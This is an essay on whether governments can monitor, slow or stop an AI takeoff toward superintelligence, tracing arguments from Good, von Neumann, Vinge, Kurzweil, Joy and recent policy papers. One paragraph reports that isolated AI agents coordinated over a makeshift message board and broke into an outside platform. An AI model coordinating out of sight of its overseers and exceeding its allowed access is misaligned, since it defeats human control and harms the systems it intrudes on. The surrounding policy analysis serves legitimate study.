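# Whether governments can control a technological takeoff toward superintelligence

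## What a takeoff is and what controlling one would mean

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The period might last weeks or decades. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the best-known term for such a change, "singularity", to a 1983 article by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He also notes that in 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann talking of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*. Vinge and Kurzweil both also claimed that governments could not hold the process back, which others dispute.

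Most accounts start the takeoff at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI. One requires only that a system do most economically valuable work at human level, while another requires that it match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts differ by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Superintelligence is further along the same scale and harder to picture. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and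 Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

Whether a takeoff counts as fast depends partly on what one measures. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called decades or centuries slow, months or years moderate, and minutes to days fast. The AI researcher Paul Christiano used economic output. On his definition, a takeoff is slow if the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, which Sarma and colleagues point out would still be extremely rapid by historical standards. The two measures can give different results, since a company's AI systems might improve very quickly in-house while the economy outside barely moves. That would be a problem for a government, because the usual economic statistics would show nothing odd until late.

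### Good's argument

The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a three-step argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
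3. Each better machine could do the same in its turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". It would leave human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever needed to make.

An intelligence explosion is a takeoff in which AI systems improve AI, so that each advance speeds the next. Good added the condition, sometimes omitted from later quotations, that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He meant people's control over a machine they have built, which is largely an engineering problem. Whether a government can control the development of such machines is a separate question, which Good's three steps do not address.

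Chalmers's version of Good's argument allows for the possibility that people prevent a takeoff. In his restatement, human-level AI leads to AI more intelligent than any human, and then to superintelligence, but he qualifies each step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and "active prevention". A nuclear war might set the technology back, or people might decide that a singularity would be bad and block the research. Chalmers holds that considerations internal to AI cannot rule out these possibilities. A reader could therefore accept every step of Good's argument and still have no view on what governments can do.

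Good's third step is also open to dispute, because a machine that can design a better one may still need a long time to do it. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that disruptive innovation depends on experiments, which take time that no amount of intelligence can remove. The paper makes an exception for purely digital work, where trial and error can run much faster, and AI research is mostly digital. For this reason, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software improvements. A developer can put an improved AI system back to work on research and development (R&D) almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

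As of December 2026, part of Good's loop is running, though people still take part in it. The AI company Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI had meant to keep a group of roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but in July 2026 some of them coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues judged in September that productivity gains from automated R&D had not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close.

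### Two singularities, and a second route

"Singularity" has several meanings, and the two most influential authors disagree on its definition. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, defines it as the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the future becomes unpredictable. He thought von Neumann had used the term to mean only ordinary progress, and that without superhuman minds there would be a glut of technical riches but no singularity. In his view, people must discard their old models of the world past that point. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two later, mainly the rise of humankind among the animals.

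Kurzweil describes the singularity as the culmination of a merger between humans and machines, and he dates it to 2045. In a question-and-answer text for the book, he describes tiny robots at work in human bodies and brains, followed by nonbiological intelligence that redesigns itself too rapidly for unenhanced people to keep up. Like other writers on the subject, he compares the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole. But he thinks people can form meaningful ideas about life after the singularity, just as physicists have learned a good deal about black holes without entering one. His confidence rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. Vinge also extrapolated from improvements in hardware, but he thought the singularity might surprise even the researchers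 who caused it.

Superintelligence might not come from AI alone, as the subtitle of Kurzweil's book, *When Humans Transcend Biology*, suggests. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Amnon Eden (2016) distinguishes a scenario in which superintelligent machines emerge from one in which people become superintelligent by merging their biology with technology. He blames this ambiguity for much of the confusion in public debate, since writers usually present the machine scenario as a threat and the human one as salvation. Vinge had already listed human-computer interfaces and biological improvements to the human intellect, alongside AI, as paths to the singularity, and thought that amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than building AI from nothing.

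Kurzweil describes the human route as three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let adults change their own genes and regrow tissues from their own cells. Nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, would supply robots the size of blood cells to repair the body and connect brains directly to one another. The result would be what he calls "human body version 2.0". He uses "robotics" chiefly to mean human-level AI. He predicts that the nonbiological part of people's intelligence will come to outweigh the biological part in the 2030s.

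This route raises the same question about the state, but for clinics and biology laboratories instead of data centres. Governments already had rules in this area when Kurzweil wrote. A regulator had just approved human trials of one of his own examples of progress, a gene therapy for high blood pressure in the lungs. He still expected political objections to end up as "stones in the water", with progress flowing around them.

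### Four tasks of control

A government controls a technology to the extent that it can monitor it, steer it, slow it or stop it. Chan and colleagues put forward measures of all four kinds, as proposals rather than existing law, and they serve well as examples:

- Monitoring: require AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems carry out.
- Steering: use tax incentives, prizes or grants of compute (computing power and the chips that supply it) to draw developers towards safety research.
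- Slowing: limit how far the capabilities of AI systems may rise within a given period.
- Stopping: have a procedure ready for pausing particular AI research workloads in a data centre.

Restraint, as distinct from control in general, covers only slowing and stopping.

A government may be able to exercise one of these kinds of control but not another. Under a reporting law, officials may learn exactly how fast a company is automating its research but have no power to interrupt it. Subsidies for safety research can shift some effort toward safety while the overall pace of development stays the same or rises. A government that cannot monitor companies, however, will struggle to slow or stop them, because it cannot tell which ones are complying. Monitoring is already difficult because AI companies use their most advanced systems internally first. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting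 rules either cover this internal use poorly or do not specify what companies must report.

According to the same paper, a badly designed mechanism for slowing development could let a government hold back R&D at every company except a favoured one. That company would carry on, so the government would have chosen a winner without restraining the technology very much.

How much governments can control also depends on how many states act together. A state acting alone can bind only the companies, laboratories and data centres on its own territory. If these include the leading developers, a slowdown there delays the worldwide frontier by roughly their lead over rivals abroad, after which the rivals set the pace. This limit affects monitoring and steering less, because a government learns something useful about its own companies whatever other governments do. Joint restraint could in principle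 hold everywhere, but it requires an agreement and verification, meaning a way for states to check that the others are complying, and even a state with firm authority at home may have neither.

Governments also face what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safe can look like a threat to another. If governments believe that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest, each has a reason to hurry and to suspect that the others are hurrying too. Rendall and colleagues still want the United States to improve AI safety through its own measures as well as through cooperation, partly because China does not yet appear to them to be racing for superintelligence.

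### Three positions

Vinge argued that governments cannot restrain a takeoff. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. His reason was that advances in automation give their owners such a strong economic, military or even artistic advantage over competitors that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This argument is strongest against a ban that some states or companies stay out of. It works against a ban that all governments enforced together only if somebody will always defect without being caught. Vinge did think people might still influence the conditions under which the singularity began.

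Others, including Chan and colleagues, think governments can restrain a takeoff if they act in time. The colleagues include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that an intelligence explosion would outrun normal policymaking, so governments must set up in advance reporting rules, means of verification and powers to pause work, then activate them as evidence comes in. The paper does not show that these measures would succeed, and it asks policymakers to weigh them against the benefits lost by delaying progress and the chance that governments would abuse the powers.

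The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think ordinary institutions will suffice because change will come more slowly than many people fear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies and remained tools. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this "does not require drastic policy interventions". In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and advises policymakers to improve resilience and promote the spread of the technology. In this account, diffusion is the slow part because people have to learn new skills and reorganise their work before a new capability changes much. In remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said he does not expect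 AI that improves itself to be an exception.

Some of the disagreement is about which process matters. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence concerns how quickly a society adopts AI's capabilities, whereas Chan and colleagues worry about how quickly AI might improve inside the companies that build it. Sarma and colleagues treat these as separate questions and allow that capabilities might advance quickly in the laboratory while the economy adapts slowly. If that happened, the evidence on diffusion could be right and a government could still find that the systems it most needed to restrain already existed.

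Vinge's prediction of when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive is separate from his claim that no ban on it would hold. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He could be wrong about the dates and still be right about bans. Superintelligence could also arrive between those dates because governments that were able to stop it chose not to.

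## The argument that no government can stop accelerating technology

The mathematician John von Neumann claimed that no ban would hold before Vinge did. His essay *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) appeared in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955, when he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. It traced the danger of new technology to the size of the earth. For two centuries, industrial societies had absorbed the strains of invention by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units, but now they were running out of room. Nuclear weapons could strike across the globe, and he expected people to learn to control the climate on the same scale, while governments remained national.

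One response would be to prohibit the most dangerous technologies. Von Neumann called this a "pseudosolution" and gave four reasons:

- The parts of technology, and the sciences beneath them, depend on one another. In the long run, only an end to all technological progress would hold back any one part.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. Officials who tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time. A division into useful and harmful subjects would probably dissolve within ten years.
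- Harmful techniques have military uses, so whoever breaks a ban gains an advantage. The ban would therefore need worldwide enforcement. But a world authority strong enough to provide it could exist only if nations had already settled their quarrels.
- Prohibition offends the whole outlook of industrial civilisation. Von Neumann thought this the most important reason. He expected people to accept such restraint only after the disasters they feared had happened.

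The half-decade estimate fits the case he knew best, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. But it weakens the argument for restraint less than he supposed. He granted that a few years' lead can matter in military secrecy, but thought that a ban on a dangerous technology would have to last. If a takeoff lasts months or a few years, a five-year delay might cover all of it. His argument about world authority also leaves out the possibility that states could agree on one prohibition and remain rivals in everything else.

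Von Neumann argued that governments cannot stop a technology, but his argument leaves room for them to monitor and steer one. He wanted them to give up war as an instrument of policy and to develop new political forms, and he put his remaining hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

Vinge's 1993 argument, that a ban only lets someone else get the technology first, relies on just the third of these reasons. It depends on rivalry, and loses its force wherever an advance gives its owner no advantage. Von Neumann's point that harmful science can't be separated from the rest would defeat a ban even among friendly nations, because nobody could say where the harmful part began. Vinge also applied his argument to safety rules. He thought any rules strict enough to confine a superhuman machine would make it less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would then favour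 the more dangerous model. If he is right, rivalry makes it harder for governments to steer the technology as well as to stop it.

### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity attempt something close to what von Neumann had dismissed. The essay grew out of a meeting with Kurzweil two years earlier. Joy feared above all that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might copy themselves, so that one laboratory accident or one terrorist could cause unlimited destruction. He called his remedy relinquishment, which meant holding back technologies that are too dangerous by leaving certain kinds of knowledge alone.

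Joy conceded that the new technologies would be harder to control than nuclear technology had been. Nuclear technology's military and commercial uses were reasonably separate, and radioactivity made tests easy to detect. Companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and anyone could copy the ideas. Enforcement would take inspections like those for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", and people would resist the loss of privacy and trade secrets. Joy still thought verification was possible, but that it would be harder when forbidden work was harder to tell from permitted work. Von Neumann had treated separating the two as impossible, whereas Joy thought the difficulty could vary between technologies.

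Joy's main precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons unilaterally. American officials had reasoned that such weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states or terrorists could then copy them easily. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. The case counts against Vinge, since a leading power gave up a military technology to make itself safer. It does not show that others will follow, because the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly kept a large weapons programme. Kurzweil mentions Soviet work on engineered pathogens in the same book where he answers Joy.

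The philosopher Max More replied within weeks, in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success. Six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised them wealth, health and military power, and governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm responsible people. He wanted open societies to develop technology faster so that they would have the best defences.

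More also had a moral objection, which does not depend on whether a ban would work. Billions of people suffer from illness and ageing that the new technologies might cure. Even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, he wrote, it would not be the most ethical choice for anyone who values the search for knowledge and progress beyond present human limits. Few governments would put those values ahead of survival. The objection is also hard to reconcile with his first one, because restraint that cannot delay a technology cannot deprive anyone of a cure. More thought that fear and public resistance were already slowing progress, which suggests that he did not believe restraint was entirely futile.

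In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy that the dangers were real and said he often ended up defending Joy against sceptics. He rejected abandoning whole fields such as nanotechnology but accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment, meaning narrow bans on particular dangerous designs. He wrote that the dispute was over how broadly to relinquish technology. The gap had narrowed further by 2005, after Joy told Kurzweil in an email that he had never intended broad relinquishment and gave a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology as an example of what he wanted. Kurzweil thought this reasonable, with two exceptions.

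### Growth in spite of regulation

Kurzweil addresses government regulation in the chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that answers his critics. He opens with a warning from Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, who told a conference in 2002 that most Americans would not simply let an elite upload itself into cyberspace. Kurzweil replies that information technologies begin as luxuries and end up almost free, so no elite can keep them to itself. But Fuerth's point was that voters would have a say, and they would have one even if the technology were cheap. Kurzweil adds that people with enhanced intelligence will win the argument because they will be better debaters, which assumes that the enhancement comes before the vote.

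Kurzweil's main evidence is historical. He writes that regulation has had "no measurable effect" on the trends in his book, all of which continued under extensive regulation. The chapter's opening summary, reprinted in the blogger Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, uses the milder phrase "little measurable effect". As examples of progress getting around restrictions, Kurzweil says that limits on US funding for embryonic stem-cell research hastened work on alternatives, and that internet telephony was bypassing many communications rules.

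Most of the rules he has in mind had other purposes, such as regulating telephone companies or making sure drugs were safe. Computers got cheaper under those rules, but that is little evidence of whether a law written to keep computers expensive would work.

Kurzweil's own comparison of industries also doesn't support the idea that regulation has no effect. The trend that matters most to his forecast is in computing, and elsewhere in the book he describes the computer industry as "largely unregulated" and credits its productivity partly to that freedom. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), which he gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he contrasted software with biotechnology, where regulations "slow down the innovation process at every step". The field with few rules advanced fastest, while he complains of delay in the heavily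 regulated one. Other differences between software and medicine may explain much of this.

A smooth growth curve could not settle the matter in any case. Suppose that the performance of computers after *t* years is

P(t) = P₀ × 2^(t/D),

where P₀ is the performance at the start and D is the time it takes to double. On a logarithmic chart, of the kind Kurzweil favours, this is a straight line whatever the value of D. A steady drag from regulation would lengthen D and make the line less steep, but the line would remain straight. To take invented figures, a doubling time of 12 months multiplies performance by 2^10, or 1,024, in ten years. A doubling time of 10 months multiplies it by 2^12, or 4,096. Someone who saw only the slower line would have no way of telling that three-quarters of the possible performance was missing.

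A complete halt might also be hard to see on a chart that covers a century and many powers of ten. If performance doubles every year, a two-year halt followed by growth at the old rate leaves performance at a quarter of what it would have been, which is a small step on such a chart. The halt would still be a success for a government that wanted two more years to prepare for superintelligence.

The curve for computing as a whole also doesn't show that particular technologies ended. In Kurzweil's own history, computing moved from electromechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. Engineers abandoned each method as a better one arrived, and the overall trend continued. He compares the trend to the pressure of a gas, which a physicist can predict without knowing where any molecule will go. The comparison may well be fair for forecasting, but a government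 that wants to prevent one kind of AI system is trying to control a particular technology rather than the overall trend.

Substitution of this sort weakens laws that forbid only one method, such as the use of embryos, because researchers can look for another way to reach the same goal. A law that forbids the goal itself, such as creating any AI system above a certain level of ability, leaves fewer ways around it, but officials then have to measure that ability.

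### The libertarian objection

Some of Kurzweil's sympathisers thought he underestimated governments. In September 2005, *Regulation, Government, "The Singularity is Near"*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, objected to his picture of incentives as gel in a packet, which flows elsewhere when a government squeezes it. The post, written by a self-described pragmatic libertarian, argued that the total amount of freedom and incentive in the world is not fixed, so bad regulation in one country can reduce it instead of moving it. It argued that people therefore have to fight for the freedom to do research, and that a futurism that treats progress as a foregone conclusion makes them passive.

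The post offers no data, but Kurzweil says that approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delays new health technologies by five to ten years, with comparable delays in other countries, and that each year's delay in treatments for heart disease causes a million American deaths. The number of deaths must be too high, since heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans in 2005 and no treatment would have saved them all, but his claim that approval causes delays is harder to dismiss. He also blames Greenpeace and other campaigners for delaying Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A, by at least five years.

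Kurzweil can reconcile these complaints with his general claim by saying that rules delay particular products while the broad trend continues. But he would then be conceding much of the case for restraint. If ordinary safety rules can delay a drug for five to ten years even when patients are desperate for it and companies stand to profit, governments can slow a valuable technology without totalitarian powers. Drug regulation doesn't show whether they could do so when rival states regard the technology as a weapon.

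### Economic suicide and the underground

Kurzweil's argument is closest to Vinge's in its premise about competition. Kurzweil writes that giving up technological advance in a competitive economy would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies, and nations". This is plausible if a country gives up all technological advance, but it applies less clearly to narrower limits. A country that gave up one class of AI system could still use other AI systems and the rest of its technology, so its economic loss would depend on how much of the benefit came from the class it gave up.

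Restraint is also possible when it requires a large sacrifice. The sacrifice gives a government a reason not to hold back alone, and the strength of that reason depends on what rivals do and how likely the technology is to harm whoever builds it. Researchers study this with formal race models. In two of Kurzweil's own examples, professions made such sacrifices, though neither case involved a military contest. In 1975, biologists paused some gene-splicing research for ten months and then adopted guidelines that, he says, they had followed strictly for thirty years. Transplant surgeons adopted a moratorium on transplanting animal organs into people because they feared the spread of viruses, although many patients were dying for lack of organs.

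Kurzweil also argues that bans drive research underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. He thinks this would make the dangers worse, because people who might develop defences would lose access to the tools they need. He cites computer viruses, which he says software companies and researchers have kept to the level of a nuisance because knowledge of how they work is widely available. He argues that responses would have been slower if governments had restricted that knowledge.

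This may be a good reason not to ban a technology, but it does not show that a ban would fail to slow it. The argument is also stronger for some technologies than for others. A pathogen that a student could make in a college laboratory, which is one of Kurzweil's fears, is much easier to develop in secret than a project that needs thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town. A ban that keeps responsible researchers from getting such equipment should also stop most irresponsible ones, unless a state is protecting them.

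Kurzweil himself accepts that the comparison with viruses does not hold for AI. Defenders of computer networks can learn from an attack and repair the damage. But he says there can be no absolute protection against "strong AI", his term for AI at or above human level, because a greater intelligence will find a way round a lesser one's defences. He also cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning that nobody can recall a self-improving AI, so its designers have to get it right the first time. The alternative to prohibition is therefore weakest for AI, the technology at the centre of the dispute.

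### Small steps and a worldwide dictatorship

Perhaps Kurzweil's strongest point is that no single project produces these technologies. He expects nanotechnology to result from hundreds of small steps, each harmless in itself, in fields as different as electronics and medicine. Strong AI would likewise come from many separate efforts in brain research, software and hardware. This makes it hard for legislators to decide which harmless step to forbid, and closing any one laboratory would change little.

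However, legislators often have to draw a line across a gradual process, as they do with speed limits. It matters more whether the last steps are as scattered as the early ones. Joy noticed that the Manhattan Project's final step toward the first atomic bomb was large and hard, and he feared that self-replicating machines might appear suddenly, without any such step. The most capable AI systems have so far been more like the bomb. The ideas behind them came from many places, but training one takes a large and expensive data centre, which a government can send inspectors to. This could change if later developers learn to reproduce the same abilities cheaply. Joy's remark that ideas are easier to copy than uranium would then fully apply.

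Kurzweil concludes from these premises that only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop the acceleration. He thinks such a system is unlikely because decentralised communication spreads power. As an example, he says a clandestine network of fax machines, photocopiers and personal computers defeated the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. He adds that even a world dictatorship would probably fail to prevent the dangers, because destructive work would continue in secret.

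The conclusion follows only for a system like the one Kurzweil describes, which gives up "the very idea of progress" on every front at once. That might well require a dictatorship. He extends the argument to narrower bans by claiming, like von Neumann, that a field such as nanotechnology cannot be separated from the rest of technology. Yet he also supports banning particular designs within nanotechnology, so he must think that some separations are possible. How much surveillance a halt to advanced AI would take is an empirical question that depends largely on how easy the necessary equipment is to find.

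### What Kurzweil would still regulate

Kurzweil thinks governments cannot stop technology, but he still wants them to regulate it and fund defences against its dangers. He would ban nanomachines that can copy themselves in the natural environment, except for an eventual defensive system and probes sent beyond the solar system. Other replicators would have to get their copying instructions from a secure central server. He agrees with Joy that scientists should not publish the genetic sequences of pathogens on the internet. He thinks each genetically modified crop needs safety testing, and that short, well-defined moratoriums like the one in 1975 may occasionally be necessary. He also wants to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defences, at first mainly against engineered viruses, and to speed up medical approval.

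Much of his programme is monitoring, and some of it is intrusive. He favours random blood tests around the world to catch new pathogens. He expects the police and intelligence agencies to use surveillance devices the size of dust particles. Once people have software running in their bodies and brains, he expects these agencies will sometimes have a legitimate need to inspect it. He recognises the potential for abuse and asks for a middle road. A state that can inspect software in its citizens' brains has more power over them than one that licenses data centres, so fear of state power alone cannot explain why he accepts such inspections but rejects broad prohibitions.

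He considers these measures inadequate for strong AI. His main proposal is to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society, so that the machines it produces will share those values. He also trusts an open market more than secret government programmes. In such a market, each small advance has to win customers' acceptance. He acknowledges that his answer is vague.

His later statements show little change on the main point. Alan quotes him as using the image of stones in a stream again in January 2020, and as saying that ethical debates had not held up any of the technologies concerned for even a week. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier complaint about Golden Rice. In 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Kurzweil declined to sign, calling the criterion too vague and warning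 that those who paused might fall far behind companies or nations that did not. He preferred more tailored safety measures, and had helped draw up voluntary AI principles at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), pays more attention to AI safety research but still opposes broad relinquishment.

### Competition as a condition

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and societies have to adapt to it. Many scholars use the term only as a criticism. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe instead tried to work out when the view would be true. He proposed selection as the mechanism. Groups that adopt militarily or economically useful technologies tend to outcompete groups that refuse them, so over long periods and across many societies, the survivors come to resemble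 one another. People's choices can therefore shape a particular machine over a few years even if technology follows a general direction over centuries.

Dafoe's account keeps what is plausible in Vinge and Kurzweil but adds conditions. The pressure is only as strong as the competition behind it, so it should weaken when rivals can make and verify an agreement, or when the technology does not help the group that adopts it. It also acts slowly. One government, or a few, may have real choices over ten years even if no society could resist the trend for a century. Kurzweil's charts cover the century, but a government facing a takeoff has to plan for a much shorter period.

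Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, challenged the assumption of inevitability more directly in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed technologies that people had slowed or declined to pursue despite their apparent value, including nuclear power, geoengineering, human cloning and a good deal of medical research. She also questioned whether AI is an ordinary arms race, since a state has no reason to race if it understands that the winner will probably lose control of its AI. This second argument depends on governments coming to share her estimate of the danger. The examples on her list need checking case by case, because a technology may stall through high costs or lack of interest rather than deliberate restraint.

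### Evidence for and against the claim

Kurzweil's version of the claim is hard to refute because he allows for temporary delays but sets no limit on how long they may last. If researchers get around a restriction, that fits his claim, and if they don't, he can call the delay temporary. Von Neumann's version is easier to test because he estimated that secrecy would last about five years, and any separation of harmful subjects from useful ones about ten.

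The best evidence against the claim would be a feasible technology with large economic or military gains that states held back for well over ten years without a world dictatorship. The gains have to be real because a technology that nobody wants doesn't need to be restrained. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had found no substitute. Shorter delays would also matter for AI if they lasted long enough for governments to make use of them.

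The strongest evidence for this argument would be a determined attempt to stop the technology that failed. Governments would have to ban the technology itself and fund enforcement, and the work would have to continue at much the same pace abroad or in secret. Repeated cheating on a joint ban that went undetected for years would support Vinge's view in particular.

In 1946 the United States presented the United Nations with the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, and the UN never adopted it. This is evidence that rivals find it hard to agree on joint restraint, but it does not show whether such an agreement would have held, because the plan was never tried.

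## Growth models and the time they leave for lawmaking

Kurzweil doubted that people could keep control partly because he thought progress would become too fast for anyone to follow. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001), he wrote that the rate of technical progress was doubling every decade and would "literally get out of our control". If so, a government could have the legal authority, money and public support to restrain a technology and still act too late, because officials have to notice that something has changed, legislators have to agree on a response, and inspectors have to enforce it.

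In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis, which took thirteen days in 1962, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

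MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up some activities more than others. It could accelerate research in mathematics or software far more than deliberation, elections or the notice periods that laws require. Their example is the FDA, which has to announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. That was slow for a pandemic, but it took weeks rather than years because the agency already had a procedure for emergency approval. A legislature that has to write such a procedure first takes much longer.

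### Why law tends to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology easily while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, firms and customers have built their plans around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. Collingridge thought governments could still exert some control, and he advised them to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up early and cost little to reverse.

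Legal scholars describe a related difficulty, the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than law. Gary Marchant, who did much to popularise the term in 2011, attributed the problem to legislators writing statutes for existing technology and to legislatures, agencies and courts having become slower. Better foresight would ease the Collingridge dilemma but would not solve the pacing problem, because a government that knows exactly what it wants can still need years to enact it.

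AI legislation can take years. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024, with many of its duties applying only after that. ChatGPT appeared 19 months into the process, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models that the original draft lacked.

### Kurzweil's equations

Whether 40 months is too long depends on how growth behaves, and in the appendix to his 2005 book Kurzweil tries to derive this from two quantities. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that V is proportional to W, because better knowledge makes better computers. He also assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help with research. Together these give

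dW/dt = kW,

where k is a constant. The solution is W = W₀e^(kt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of (ln 2)/k years.

Kurzweil considers this conservative because innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. A better circuit and a better algorithm each make a computer several times faster, and someone who has both gets the product of the two gains. He therefore looks at equations in which growth responds more strongly to existing knowledge, such as

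dW/dt = kW².

Dividing both sides by W² and integrating gives 1/W₀ − 1/W = kt, which rearranges to

W = W₀/(1 − kW₀t).

The denominator falls to zero at time T = 1/(kW₀), where W becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity and the curve a hyperbola. Each doubling takes half of the time left until T, so it takes half as long as the one before.

Kurzweil, the author most closely associated with the singularity, mentions this equation but does not believe in a mathematical singularity. He finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and he thinks his data fit slower growth. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in mid-century, and every year by about 2000. He concludes that growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

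He gets the double exponential in two ways. One is to add the resources that people devote to computing, N, which have also grown exponentially, at some rate g. Knowledge then grows as

dW/dt = ke^(gt)W, with the solution W = W₀ exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

A network effect can also produce a double exponential, because if each user gains in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, W, the total gain is proportional to W log W. Both curves become extremely steep, but neither reaches infinity in finite time.

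The version with N gives governments more influence over growth than Kurzweil's argument about regulation does. N stands for money, equipment and people, all of which a state can tax, ration or redirect. If a government held N constant, growth would be an ordinary exponential again. Kurzweil would probably answer that N recovers from such shocks, since he thinks the economy returned to its earlier path even after the Great Depression. But governments were trying to end the Depression, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if they wanted to keep investment down.

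### A law that takes 40 months

An example with invented figures shows how the two kinds of growth differ for a lawmaker. Suppose that a legislature starts work on a law today and takes as long as the EU did, and that W first doubles after two years in both of the simpler models. In the hyperbolic model, T is then four years.

| Months since the start | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
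| 24 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 36 | 2.8 times | 4 times |
| 40 (law in force) | 3.2 times | 6 times |
| 42 | 3.4 times | 8 times |
| 45 | 3.7 times | 16 times |
| 48 | 4 times | infinite |

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are hard to tell apart for the first two years. Even at month 40 they differ by less than a factor of two, and a well-drafted law might cope with that. The danger is a small further delay. If negotiations overrun by five months, W rises from 3.2 to 3.7 times its starting value under exponential growth, but from 6 to 16 times under hyperbolic growth.

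The time between a warning and a disaster shrinks in the same way. If officials notice the change when W reaches 4 times its starting value, and serious harm begins at 16 times, exponential growth leaves them four years to act, while hyperbolic growth leaves them nine months. Nine months is enough to use a power they already have but probably not enough to create a new one.

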